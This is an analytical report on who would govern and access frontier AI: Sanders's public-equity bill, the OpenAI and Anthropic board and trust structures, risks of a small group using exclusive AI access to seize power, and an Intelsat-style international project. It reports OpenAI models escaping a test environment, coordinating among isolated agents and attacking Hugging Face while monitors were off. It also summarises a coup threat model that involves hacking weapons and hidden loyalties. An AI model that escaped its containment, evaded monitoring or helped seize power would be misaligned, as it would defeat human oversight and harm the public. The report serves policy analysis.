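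But half the votes is not a majority, so if all the private shareholders opposed the commission, the vote would be tied, and a tie usually leaves existing directors and policies in place. On its own, the commission could block a merger that needed shareholders' approval, but it could not force a company to cut its prices. It would probably still win most elections at a company with many small shareholders, since some of them never vote, but it might not at one with a few large investors. OpenAI and Anthropic also have unusual boards, so half the shares may not give the commission half the seats. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the plan of a Senate candidate in Michigan, would avoid ties by putting half the board seats plus one under public control.

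Another clause would forbid the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This is sensible, because a shareholder with half of every developer could turn them into a cartel. However, the clause could also prevent the commission from imposing the same free allowance on OpenAI and Anthropic, or from making all the companies delay a dangerous model. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, but if the commission could slow only one company at a time without risking a violation, the others would move ahead.

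Even with a majority, the commission would have no vote at a Chinese developer and no control over weights that anyone can already download. It could not overrule an export-control order or allocate more computing power than exists. Owning part of a company through the fund would not entitle anyone to use its models, and a citizen refused access to a superintelligence could complain to a commissioner but would have no right to an answer.

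### Smaller stakes without the control

OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April, in the same paper as its Right to AI. Semafor describes a fund of donated shares that would pay returns directly to citizens. Sam Altman reportedly imagined a mix of Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company.

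A 5% stake would be worth $700 billion if every company behind Sanders's estimate took part, which is a generous assumption. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $103. If only OpenAI and Anthropic donated shares, and each was worth $1 trillion, the annual payment would be about $15. Neither amount would buy much access to a frontier model, and a 5% shareholder can rarely block a company's decisions.

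President Trump took up the idea on 5 June. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies (Fortune, 2026). He did not say how large the pieces would be, and Munis reports that the White House had not explained how it would use a stake. Some leading AI companies had not expected the announcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

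The Trump administration has already acquired shares in companies without a bill like Sanders's. It negotiated a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025. By June 2026 it had taken or announced stakes or similar rights in more than 20 companies, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Cato objects that these deals bypass Congress and lack rules on funding and transparency. Sanders's bill is much better on transparency, since it would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter.

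Altman told Sanders that he supported public equity but not a 50% stake. In an Associated Press interview that Newsday published, Sanders said that people like Altman and Trump might be trying to "buy off the public" with 5%. He has a point about control, because a small donated stake would change who shares the profits but leave the same people in charge.

### The government as owner and regulator

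Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who criticised Glasswing, shares the senator's aims but thinks ownership would undermine them. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that a government that profits from AI companies will want to weaken regulation, suppress competition and push AI into places where it does not belong. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but has not made them greener.

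Norway's fund is a poor test, because it may not hold more than 10% of a company's votes. A closer comparison is Equinor, an energy company in which the Norwegian state directly owns about two-thirds of the shares. It still mostly produces oil and gas, which supports the objection. Senator Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by letting the commission put public goals ahead of profit. But Congress would write the rules for AI and also spend the dividends, and nothing in the bill would stop it from favouring the dividends.

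The conflict extends to prices, because Americans would gain as owners and lose as users when a company charged more. People in other countries would pay the same high prices and receive no dividend, so the commission would have a financial reason to charge them as much as possible. The revenue from abroad could be very large if much of the world needed the superintelligence.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier would separate the two goals. A tax on data centres' energy use or on tokens would raise the money, and a public model like Switzerland's Apertus would compete with private companies. This design is cleaner, and the tax would raise revenue even when a company makes no profit. But Apertus is too weak to put much pressure on commercial prices, and a tax gives the public no say in what a private developer does with a superintelligence. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If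 the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, favouring full public ownership if investors abandon those companies.

### Property rights and moving abroad

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web. *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership* (Boulard, 2026) quotes an objection in the magazine *Reason* that companies would have to surrender stock even if their charters or shareholders didn't allow it. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Congress has broad power to tax, but a court might not accept that a compulsory transfer of half a company is a tax.

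Sanders replies that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the proceeds, as Alaskans share the proceeds of oil. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* cites Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that Alaska and Norway already owned or controlled the resources that fill their funds. Sanders's argument has some force for language models, which could not exist without other people's writing. It does not explain why the right share is half, or why a chip maker should pay it too. People all over the world wrote the training data, but only Americans would benefit.

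The bill includes rules for AI companies that try to leave the United States. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US tax law would still treat the group as American when the old shareholders kept a majority, or when the group's managers and a significant part of its business remained in the United States. Groups with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt. These rules would probably stop moves that existed only on paper, but they would do little to stop founders from starting their next company in London or Singapore. American users might then depend on a developer over which the commission had no influence.

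*The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Sanders's wider programme contradicts itself. It notes that in March he proposed halting data centres until Congress passes safety laws, which would hold back the companies meant to supply his $7 trillion. He has since also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He told reporters that he wanted to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no", and the proposals are more consistent if that is his main aim.

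Schena (2026), a scholar of sovereign wealth funds, cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. But the bill, S. 4825, had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. It went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further progress by August. Unless the bill becomes law first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

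## Who governs OpenAI and Anthropic

Senator Sanders wants the public to hold half the votes at every large AI company. At OpenAI and Anthropic, even investors have little say over who sits on the board. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders control the election of the other three. These structures are supposed to let the companies put the public's interests ahead of profit.

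Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Neither purpose settles who should have access to a model, because directors could disagree about whether humanity gains more if everyone can buy a superintelligence or if the company withholds it.

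Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so a customer who was refused access could not use this law. The shareholders must together own at least 2% of the company, but if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is also enough. Anthropic's listing on 19 November therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, since thousands of investment funds could afford that stake. Winning would still be hard, because Delaware courts rarely overrule directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

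### OpenAI's foundation and its conditions

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026), OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. The foundation has a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that others can too.

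The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have challenged the restructuring. They agreed not to object in return for conditions that the California Attorney General (2025) set out in a signed agreement. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against shareholders' financial interests as they usually would. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

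These conditions give public officials a role at OpenAI that they don't have at Anthropic. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its own power to appoint directors. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. But an attorney general is an elected politician with many other duties, and would have to learn of a problem before acting on it.

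The main weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, said that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The conditions require at least two directors who serve only the foundation, but for most of the first year there was only one, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

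There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked the company to delay two models and had delayed others by requesting more information. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, accepts this as encouraging but found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had any staff to help with oversight. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization", although it can halt a release.

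### What happens if OpenAI declares AGI

Another check used to come from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest business partner, whose contract tied some of its rights to the arrival of AGI. Willison (2026) traces how the terms changed. Under the October 2025 version, an independent expert panel had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies' announcement said this research included models meant only for internal use. OpenAI could therefore have built an AGI, kept it in-house and, once the panel verified it, denied access to Microsoft, the only outside company with a contractual claim to it.

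In April 2026 the companies replaced much of this with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030 whether or not it reaches AGI. Less money now depends on whether OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, which should make a declaration more honest. It is less clear whether the licence covers a system that OpenAI never turns into a product. None of the published terms would give the public access to an AGI or require OpenAI to tell the government that it had one.

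### Anthropic's trust and what the listing changed

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and three of them carry votes but no right to any of the company's money.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost no votes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of general votes, including those for three directors |
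| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to hold the company to its public purpose. It has five seats, and the trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four members in October as Stubbs, the global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees have no financial interest in the company, but Cuéllar's move shows that they can hope for a job there.

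The trust already had the right to elect four directors before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), ordinary shareholders had elected two of the other three and holders of preferred shares had elected one. The founders now have a majority of the votes for all three seats, so the listing moved power from investors to founders. If the founders cannot agree, their shares vote in the same proportions as everyone else's.

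The founders can also limit the trust, with help from the staff. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), explains that for one of the trust's four board seats, if the trust picks a new director or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let the employees decide. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Three directors chosen by the founders and one protected by the employees would make a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

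Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. If so, it probably has to act through the directors it elects, because its shares carry no vote on general matters. That power was incomplete in October, when one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties under the charter then in force.

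Some critics worry that trustees like Anthropic's have too much power. Fortune (2026) compares them to the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whom its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. Those directors' political positions led several American states to sell pension investments in Unilever. Trustees who choose their own successors could likewise block a sensible release for years, and neither customers nor voters could replace them. But Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors, not run the company themselves, which weakens this objection.

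Once most of the founders have left, their special shares will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a quick takeover of the board harder. The trust would then be the most powerful body in the company.

### If a company kept a superintelligence to itself

Suppose OpenAI or Anthropic finishes training a system far ahead of every other, and the company's chief executive decides, for security reasons, that only a dozen senior colleagues may use it.

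At first he could probably do this at either company. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe to release, after advice from an internal safety group. The attorneys general did not specify which employees may use an unreleased model. Kevin Frazier, who proposed the Token Floor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's management to take such decisions to the board.

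OpenAI's foundation could demand to use any superintelligent system the company builds, because the company promised the California Attorney General that it would give the foundation free access to its models and research where the foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. The published outline of Anthropic's trust includes no comparable right. The foundation's right would be much more useful if it had its own technical staff and shared fewer directors with the company.

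It is less certain what the safety committee could do. Its best-known power is to halt a release, which wouldn't help if the chief executive didn't want to release anything. But it also reviews how the company develops and deploys models, and the company agreed to give it the right to approve actions that concern safety and security. Kolter could argue that a dozen people with sole control of a superintelligence are a security problem. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never published the contract that defines this right or explained how it interprets "safety and security". As a last resort, the foundation could appoint new directors, who could dismiss the chief executive.

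Anthropic's trust would have to do something similar, replacing directors until a majority of the board was willing to dismiss Dario Amodei, subject to the employees' vote on one seat. It would first have to learn about the system. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A decision to carry on as before and release nothing might not count as such an action.

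Outsiders would hear even less. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so an executive's use of the system to win elections or corner markets might not count. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use, but Congress has not passed it. Developers can choose whether to tell federal officials about the model's hacking ability before releasing it.

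Both companies have recently agreed to let outside researchers work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to an employee's ("An update on independent evaluators", 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. These researchers may be the outsiders most likely to notice a secret system, unless the chief executive hides it from them too.

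Information can fail to reach overseers even when nobody is hiding it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running during those tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee knew about earlier escapes. If OpenAI's staff missed this, part-time directors could easily miss a few executives using a model for private purposes.

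Directors may also use their powers and lose. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. The episode still shows that a board's ability to use its legal authority over a chief executive depends on whether the staff will accept its decision. If a superintelligence could do the employees' work, a chief executive would need their support less, and their threat to resign would no longer be a restraint either.

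### Could a small group use exclusive access to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers the political version of this problem. They note that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. A usurper needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and these people can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, the usurper no longer needs their cooperation.

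Their argument about exclusive access has four steps. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project may improve its systems so quickly that competitors fall far behind. A few executives or officials could restrict the best system to themselves, using security as a reason or an excuse. They could put millions of copies of it to work on hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy. Finally, they could hack military robots and other automated weapons to take control of them, or build their own. They might not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

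Davidson and his colleagues describe two related dangers that do not require keeping the system itself secret. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI that obeys only him. Or a developer could train a hidden loyalty into its models, sell them to the armed forces, and wait to exploit that loyalty.

The first step is uncertain because competitors may keep catching up within months, as Goldstein and Salib argue, and a coup would be much harder against opponents with nearly equal systems. The last step is also difficult, because factories take time to build and people would notice a private army of robots. Hacking weapons that a state has already deployed would be faster, so the danger depends heavily on how far armed forces automate and how well they secure their systems. The superintelligence might also refuse to help or pursue its own aims. The argument therefore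 doesn't show that a coup is likely, but a company's good intentions are still a poor safeguard, because an executive who isn't planning a coup today would have the means to carry one out later.

Their proposed safeguards include:

- giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that none has a monopoly
- training models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, whoever asks
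- checking models for hidden loyalties
- logging and reviewing internal use, including use by senior executives
- having armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier.

The OpenAI Foundation's right to use the company's models is a weak form of shared access. A stronger form would include people independent of the company, such as legislators, courts and opposition parties. Each new user might leak or misuse the system, but letting users query it through a controlled service, without giving them the weights, would reduce that risk. Making the government the only other user would not solve the problem of concentrated access, since a president, who already commands an army, could be more dangerous with sole access than a chief executive.

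MacAskill and Moorhouse, who call this danger human takeover, also argue that people can leave many hard questions about the future until AI can help answer them, but only if decision-makers receive the advice in time and are willing to take it. If a developer's executives had superintelligent advisers while the legislators writing rules for them had only human staff, the executives could anticipate objections and draft loopholes without breaking any law. Giving legislators and judges early access would reduce that advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see an advantage in agreeing to share power now, while nobody knows who will be ahead, because a company or country that is sure of winning has little reason to sign.

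### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer's power to refuse a government can protect the public from that government, but it can also let a private company overrule elected leaders. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over this power in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

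Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI could combine scattered personal data into a detailed picture of anyone's life in ways the law had not foreseen. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for illegal surveillance and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces carry out lawful operations. After the talks failed, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors not to do business with it. The designation is meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on American systems.

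Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order permanently blocks the measures challenged in that case. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the order leaves the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else.

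The second case was narrower and went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic lost in late September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's label, with one dissenting. According to the conservative commentator Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the court reasoned that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic had defeated the broader campaign against it, but this label remained in place, and the company was considering its options.

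The Pentagon has a good argument that a commander cannot depend on a system whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. But that is a reason to choose another supplier, not to make contractors stop using Claude for unrelated work. If Davidson and his colleagues are right that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, a supplier's refusal could become one of the few checks left. That check would be fragile, because the government needs only one capable developer to agree. OpenAI has its own contract with the Pentagon, and as of September it had not disclosed whether the foundation's safety committee reviewed it.

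## An international project modelled on Intelsat

Several governments could build a superintelligence together, so that neither a company nor a single state controlled it. The most detailed plan comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation of states that had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade after 1964.

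### How Intelsat shared its satellites

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned to build a global satellite system. US officials feared a private monopoly that would mostly serve rich countries, and they wanted to spread American influence in the developing world. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress created a separate company, COMSAT, in 1962 to set up a system with other countries. Nineteen countries settled the terms in two years, and by 1969 the satellites reached every continent.

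Each country's quota determined how much it paid, how much of the system it owned and how many votes it had. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists the original quotas. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. Vatican City had 0.05%. The negotiators estimated how much each country would use the system from its international telephone traffic. New members reduced everyone's quota, but newcomers could hold no more than 17% between them, which kept the American share just above half. (Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the 17% rule would then have let it fall just below half.)

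The United States could therefore win an ordinary vote alone. The treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required it to win the support of members with a further 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the standards for ground stations and the price of using the system. On a few urgent matters, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

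A country could use the satellites without owning any part of them, because the treaty aimed to "permit all States to have access to the global system". Intelsat also had rules against price discrimination. When competition later forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too.

The 1964 terms were temporary. At the talks on a permanent agreement, Kuwait complained that if shares depended on use, fewer than ten countries would control more than two-thirds of them (*Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969)). Under the original quotas, the United States and Britain alone held that much. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned. It capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, COMSAT's share had fallen to 19% by 1996 but was still the largest.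 By then, competitors were complaining that Intelsat's status as an intergovernmental body gave it unfair advantages, and it became a private company in 2001.

### Forethought's plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". The organisation would first build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts, and then build superintelligence. The author calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

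The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, could join later but would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out.

| Holder | Share of the organisation | Votes |
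|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
| Later members, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to do the work, but it would own the models.

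Members would need the organisation's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold. Inspectors would also have to check that the model was not gaining "the capability to meaningfully automate AI R&D". Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The organisation would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, at least six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

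A non-member country that stayed below the training limit and did not attack members would be in good standing. It could buy API access to models that the organisation had "chosen to make open-access". It would also receive some of the profits, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". Countries that broke the rules would be "cut out of any AI-related trade".

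Members would get all this plus votes, profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy advanced chips. But the draft does not give any member, even a founder, a right to use the strongest model, and it sets no rule on price. The plan's summary promises non-members "cheap" access, while the treaty text says only that they can purchase it. The lack of a price rule is a serious gap in a monopoly whose owners share the profits. Intelsat handled pricing better by requiring broad agreement on what to charge.

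### A vote on access

Suppose Brazil joins after the founders, buys a 3% share and asks to use the organisation's best model, which the founders already use, but the United States objects.

The draft treats "when to deploy a model" as a major decision but does not mention who may use a model already in service. If this counts as an ordinary decision, the United States can refuse with its 52% of the votes, even if every other country supports Brazil. If it counts as a major one, Brazil needs two-thirds of the votes and still cannot win without the United States, because the other countries together have at most 48%.

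Anyone who already had access would have more protection if the United States wanted to cut them off for breaking the rules, because enforcement is a major decision, for which the United States would normally need allies. The plan is inconsistent about how many. Forethought's explanation requires the support of two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes, but the treaty text mentions only the votes. Companies cannot vote, and the organisation would sell the last 23% of shares gradually. Until another country bought some of those shares, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 voting shares, or at least 67.5%. Under the treaty text, it could then make every major decision alone, unless unsold shares were also counted.

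The founders' vote is therefore essential, because it would let any four founders block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, for example, might refuse to deploy the next model until the United States agreed to give Brazil access. Brazil's access would then depend on how much those four cared about it. A better rule would give every member the same access to any deployed model unless two-thirds voted to refuse it. That would be closer to Intelsat's promise of access for all states, though the United States would find it harder to accept for a superintelligence than for telephone calls.

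### Selling shares worldwide, or sending inspectors

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary listed companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere buy their shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Each company would decide what to sell, to whom and at what price. Its host government could block unsafe products but would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Senator Sanders's tax of half a company's shares would break that promise.

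Bostrom's main argument is that property law already exists and has survived many political crises, whereas a new international body might take years to create and would be untested. He also argues that rich and powerful people in many countries would have a reason to defend the company, because they would lose money if the host country seized it.

Bostrom concedes that poor people would own very little of a project owned by shareholders, but argues that they would own even less of a US government project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans owned equally would score 0.96. This is a good argument against a US government project but a weaker one against a project with many member states.

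Owning shares doesn't guarantee influence or access. Anthropic's outside investors, for example, have little say over its board. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict sales of the best AI for military reasons, and that rivals such as China would probably continue their own projects. He expects foreign investment to make those projects only slightly less urgent.

In a 2023 post, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate that would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The inspectorate could restrict deployment, but it would not build a model or give anyone access to one. The leaders also raised the possibility that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing developers would join.

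| | Who builds the system | Who decides access and price |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Contractors managed by COMSAT | Member states, with a special majority for prices |
| Forethought's plan | Companies hired by member states | Member states, probably by simple majority |
| Open Global Investment | Companies with shareholders worldwide | The company, within its host's laws |
| OpenAI's inspectorate | Existing developers | The developers, within the inspectors' limits |

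OpenAI has since paid more attention to distribution. In February 2026, Sam Altman was still asking for "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). In May, the company said it would support a US-led body that included China (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)). In June, Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development. In July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)).

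This forum would use access as a reward, much as Forethought's plan does for countries in good standing. But private developers would still own the models, and Altman's outline does not specify who would judge whether a country had followed the rules. SiliconANGLE adds that cheating would be hard to detect because outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI was emphasising technical standards, including standards for AI that improves itself. None of these later proposals includes the joint project of 2023.

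### Would the United States join?

Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent because the United States chose to share a satellite system it could have built alone, though no ally forced it to. It wanted influence in poorer countries and needed ground stations there. It might have a similar motive now, since a joint project could offer other countries an alternative to Chinese models.

Forethought adds that partners could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee deliveries of chips. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would contribute $520 billion. That is less than the US government would pay for a project of its own, but private investors currently pay for frontier training, so the contribution would be a new expense for the US Treasury.

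Allies could also put pressure on the United States. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and other countries could close their markets to American AI. These threats would weaken once the United States had enough chips to build superintelligent AI. Without Taiwan, the founding countries would also not control the whole chip supply chain.

The current US government shows no interest in such a project. In September President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, and that it was well ahead of China and would stay there (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). Global regulation is not quite the same as a project with an American majority, but a leader who expects to win alone has little reason to accept partners with a veto. Forethought replies that governments would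 behave very differently if they thought superintelligence was close. That is plausible, but they might also respond by nationalising their own developers.

### One project or several

Forethought wants a monopoly, at least for a while, because a developer with no close competitor can pause without being overtaken. Even a pause of a few months could be valuable if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and its developers needed time to check its safety. A single project could also hold back the most dangerous uses and would have fewer copies of the model weights to protect.

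The advantage depends on the project being ahead. If China stayed outside and was only six months behind, the members would feel much the same pressure as companies do today. Forethought wants the project to try to prevent this by paying for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, and accepts that in return for more control later. That is a bad trade for anyone who doubts that the members would use their lead to slow down.

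A monopoly also removes the protection of having several developers, where a customer refused by one can go to another and a mistake by one need not spread to the rest. Forethought lists bureaucracy, abuse of power and reduced innovation among the drawbacks. The plan's author has become more hesitant about the idea since writing it, partly because AI self-improvement may be slower than expected.

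If AI improved itself very quickly, the members' votes could matter far more than votes in a satellite company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might gain a large enough advantage to become, in effect, a world government. Its board would have the final say over what the AI was trained to value and whom it obeyed. Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government or company, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian.

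The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people but would hold 67% of the shares, just enough to pass any major decision together. Forethought calls this unjust but thinks the United States would refuse anything much fairer. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including everyone on Earth would multiply it only about ten times more. But this counts people whose governments have a seat, and most of them would have little influence over the project. A US president with 52% of the votes could make every ordinary decision alone, so the protection against dictatorship depends almost entirely on which decisions count as major.

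A project led by the United Nations would be more representative and more likely to include China. Forethought rejects the idea as less feasible and worries that it could lead to deadlock in the Security Council and concessions to authoritarian states.

### Could the members stop the United States from taking over?

The split weights and kill switches are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI has been built. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key so that any six of nine holders can reconstruct it, while any five learn nothing about it. This would protect a stored model well. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so usable weights would be in American data centres whenever the model was serving users. American soldiers or engineers in the building might be able to copy them before anyone abroad noticed.

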